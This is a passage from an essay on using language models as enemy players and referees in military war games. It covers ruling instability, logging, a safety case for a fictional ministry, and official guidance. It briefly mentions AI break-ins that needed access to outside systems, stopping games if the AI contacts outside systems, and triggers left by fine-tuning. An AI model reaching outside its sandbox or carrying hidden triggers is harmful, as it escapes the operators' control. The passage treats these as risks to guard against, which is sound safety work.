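This matters more when a conclusion rests on fewer rulings. One conclusion in Epstein's exercise, based on 190 rulings, held in all nine games under every method and model on the first run, and failed in only one game on a repeat run. Another, based on 15 rulings, held in six games under the fixed rule and all nine under the panel, and the number of games in which it held changed again for every model that Epstein ran a second time.

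A planning game can easily produce the weaker kind of conclusion. Suppose Torvia takes the strait only if three rulings go its way. If each ruling independently has a 15 percent chance of changing on a second run, roughly Epstein's figure for free rulings, the chance that at least one changes is 1 − 0.85³, or about 39 percent. If each has a 4 percent chance, which is within the semi-rigid range, the result is about 12 percent.

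The panel's models in Epstein's test could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings. Disagreement among them was also a poor guide to which rulings were fragile, since outcomes changed 10.5 percent of the time when the models disagreed most and 9.1 percent when they disagreed least. A ministry therefore has to run the rulings again rather than rely on the referee to signal doubt.

Epstein wants organisers to publish an "adjudication statement" with any exercise that an AI judges. It would describe the method, the exact model and its settings, the instructions, agreement between judges, the judge's share of the result and any human audit. It would also give the number of rulings behind each conclusion and the share that change on a repeat run. Epstein's own statement has gaps because the experiment had no human audit and did not record the exact model versions.

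A good log would reduce the opacity. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) uses a text adventure in which one model translates the player's words into one of six permitted operations, ordinary code decides the effect, and another model narrates. The log records the player's words, the proposed operation and the one the code accepted. In a war game, it would show whether "follow the tanker" had become "ram the tanker". Putting the rules in code also helps because a persuasive player can argue with rules written as text. APL's GenWar also keeps a digital log, and its programme manager told Defense News that staff can use it afterwards to trace how decisions were made.

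### A safety case for Torvia

Suppose Aldmark's defence ministry wants to test its plan for keeping the strait open. It gives an ordinary model Torvia's prompt, adds a fixed table of weapon ranges and uses a second model as a semi-rigid referee. The main claim of its safety case could read:

> Officers may use these games to find weaknesses in the plan for the Orsk Strait, but not to estimate how likely Torvia is to attack, what losses to expect, or what would make its government back down.

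The table sets out the rest of the case and how much evidence supports each part.

| Part | What the ministry would do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Treat each weakness as a lead and check it by other means | Thin: isolated examples, such as the fuel shortage at the Army staff college |
| Fidelity | Have specialists rate moves by the model and a human Red team without knowing which are which | Mostly missing: Wolfe's reviewers judged one game with no human Red |
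| Separation | Avoid fine-tuning, turn memory off and use a new session for serious questions | Good in laboratories, untested in ministries |
| Tool access | Allow text only and test that the machine cannot reach outside systems | Strong: the 2026 break-ins all needed a route to outside systems |
| Transcripts | Attach a label to each of Torvia's claims and keep it there when anyone copies the text | The danger is real, but nobody has shown that labels survive AI summaries |
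| Human review | Show the game master Torvia's private reasons and have an outsider audit a sample of rulings | Mixed: NSI's light review missed two factual errors |
| Stopping | Set the conditions in writing before the first game | Ways to measure some of them exist, but the limits are a matter of judgement |

Fidelity is the weakest part of the safety case. Lamparth and colleagues showed that researchers can compare models with teams of experts, and they published their code and most of their data, so an auditor could repeat the analysis. But their models played American officials, and researchers cannot include the real enemy in such a comparison.

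That is why the permitted use is narrow. If Torvia's attack suggests that Aldmark has too few minesweepers, the staff can count them without trusting the AI playing Torvia. They have no similar way to check a claim that Torvia would retreat after losing two ships.

How transcripts are handled matters because exercise material has triggered a real military response before. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* recounts how, on 9 November 1979, someone mistakenly transmitted a recorded missile-attack scenario beyond the headquarters of North American air defence. American aircraft took off. Built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes.

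The article describes a similar hypothetical accident with AI. One assistant summarises a fictional missile strike, a second turns the summary into a staff briefing, and a third uses the briefing to propose an urgent response. The exercise label is lost during these steps, and an officer sees three reports that seem to agree. The article recommends lasting labels, access permissions that expire, and trials in which staff deliberately introduce such faults. Aldmark could run a trial with little effort by marking ten of Torvia's false claims and searching staff papers for them a month later.

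The ministry would stop the games if Torvia contacted anything outside the exercise, if the supplier changed the model, or if something Torvia had invented appeared in a real assessment. It would also stop them if Torvia kept offering mediation, because officers would no longer be facing the enemy described in the safety case. The referee might be allowed to change at most 10 percent of outcomes when a game is repeated. That figure is invented, but the semi-rigid referees that Epstein ran twice would have stayed within it, and the free ones would not.

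If the ministry fine-tuned Torvia, it would also have to keep that copy of the model away from staff work, since inoculation prompting can leave triggers behind.

### Human games would often fail too

A war gamer could reasonably object that few human games meet this standard, yet ministries use human games in planning. League and Dawson write in War on the Rocks that most of the self-described analytic games they reviewed had not adequately measured statistical significance, accounted for errors and biases, or run enough controls. They attribute the small number of runs to limited resources.

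Many of the checks would also improve games run by people. Stephen Downes-Martin, a war-gaming specialist whom Epstein cites, treats the adjudicator as the game's dominant player, and human referees rarely say how many of their rulings a conclusion depends on.

Still, there are reasons to hold the AI version to a higher standard. Every office that uses the same model gets the same blind spots, whereas different human Red teams make at least some different mistakes. Hundreds of automated runs can also look more scientific than they are. Another article in War on the Rocks warns against assuming that more technology makes a war game more rigorous.

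A sensible standard would compare the AI game with the human game it would replace. A safety case has to reduce risk to an appropriate level, not to zero, so the ministry could try to show that its AI game is no more misleading than the human one. Someone would then also have to measure how misleading the human game is.

### The cost, and what stress tests can do

The fidelity comparison needs specialists and a human Red team, and an AI Red was attractive because such people are scarce. A large ministry could spread the cost over many games, but a small college probably couldn't afford the comparison.

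A general rule could also end harmless games. Wargaming Weekly's *What have I learnt from my first AI-adjudicated wargame?* describes an AI-refereed game about a zombie outbreak. That game is unlikely to change any army's doctrine.

Matlin and Riedl reply by distinguishing stress tests from consequential use. They think open-ended games should, for now, be used to test AI agents that may influence decisions. For example, Aldmark could put an AI adviser through a hundred games against Torvia. If the adviser recommends sinking a ferry because it believed a forged message, the ministry has found a real fault, even if Torvia is unrealistic.

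A clean record is much less informative. An adviser that fails in 3 percent of games still has about a 5 percent chance of getting through a hundred games without failing (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). It might also fail against an enemy unlike Torvia. The games can therefore justify rejecting the adviser, but not putting it on a commander's staff.

The distinction deals with the zombie game, since nobody uses its results, but it does not answer the objection about human games. It also fits officer schools poorly, because a class that practises against Torvia is neither testing an AI agent nor writing a plan. Taken literally, Matlin and Riedl's account of the proper use of open-ended games excludes such a class, which seems too strict. A short safety case would cover most of the risk if it ruled out tools and saved memory and required a list of Torvia's false claims to be handed out afterwards.

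A low-stakes game can also become consequential later. A brainstorming session needs no safety case until someone cites it in a briefing, but by then it may be hard to reconstruct how it was run. The organisers should therefore state on the results what they may be used for.

### Official rules so far

Matlin and Riedl's proposal is not binding, but official guidance already covers parts of it. According to Epstein's summary, a British handbook on influence war games recommends giving the reasoning behind rulings, stating how confident the adjudicators are in them, red-teaming the adjudication and rotating the adjudicators. Under the German armed forces' handbook, rulings should be quick, consistent and openly explained. An AI referee could follow all of this advice, but statements of confidence would be of little use from models that never express uncertainty.

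NATO's revised AI strategy emphasises traceability and governability, according to Eurasia Review. Traceability is a reason to keep logs and labels, and governability is a reason to set conditions for stopping. These are general principles for AI, so a war gamer would still have to decide what evidence is enough.

The firmest rules concern real nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* cites a provision in the US defence authorisation act for 2025 that calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and a 2024 agreement between Xi Jinping and Joe Biden that AI should never have the authority to launch. Neither would stop a human planner from basing a nuclear plan on games against an AI enemy.

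Armed forces may have unpublished internal rules for AI war games. The US Department of War's planned funding review works against this proposal, because an organiser may have to add an AI Red before anyone has tested its fidelity.
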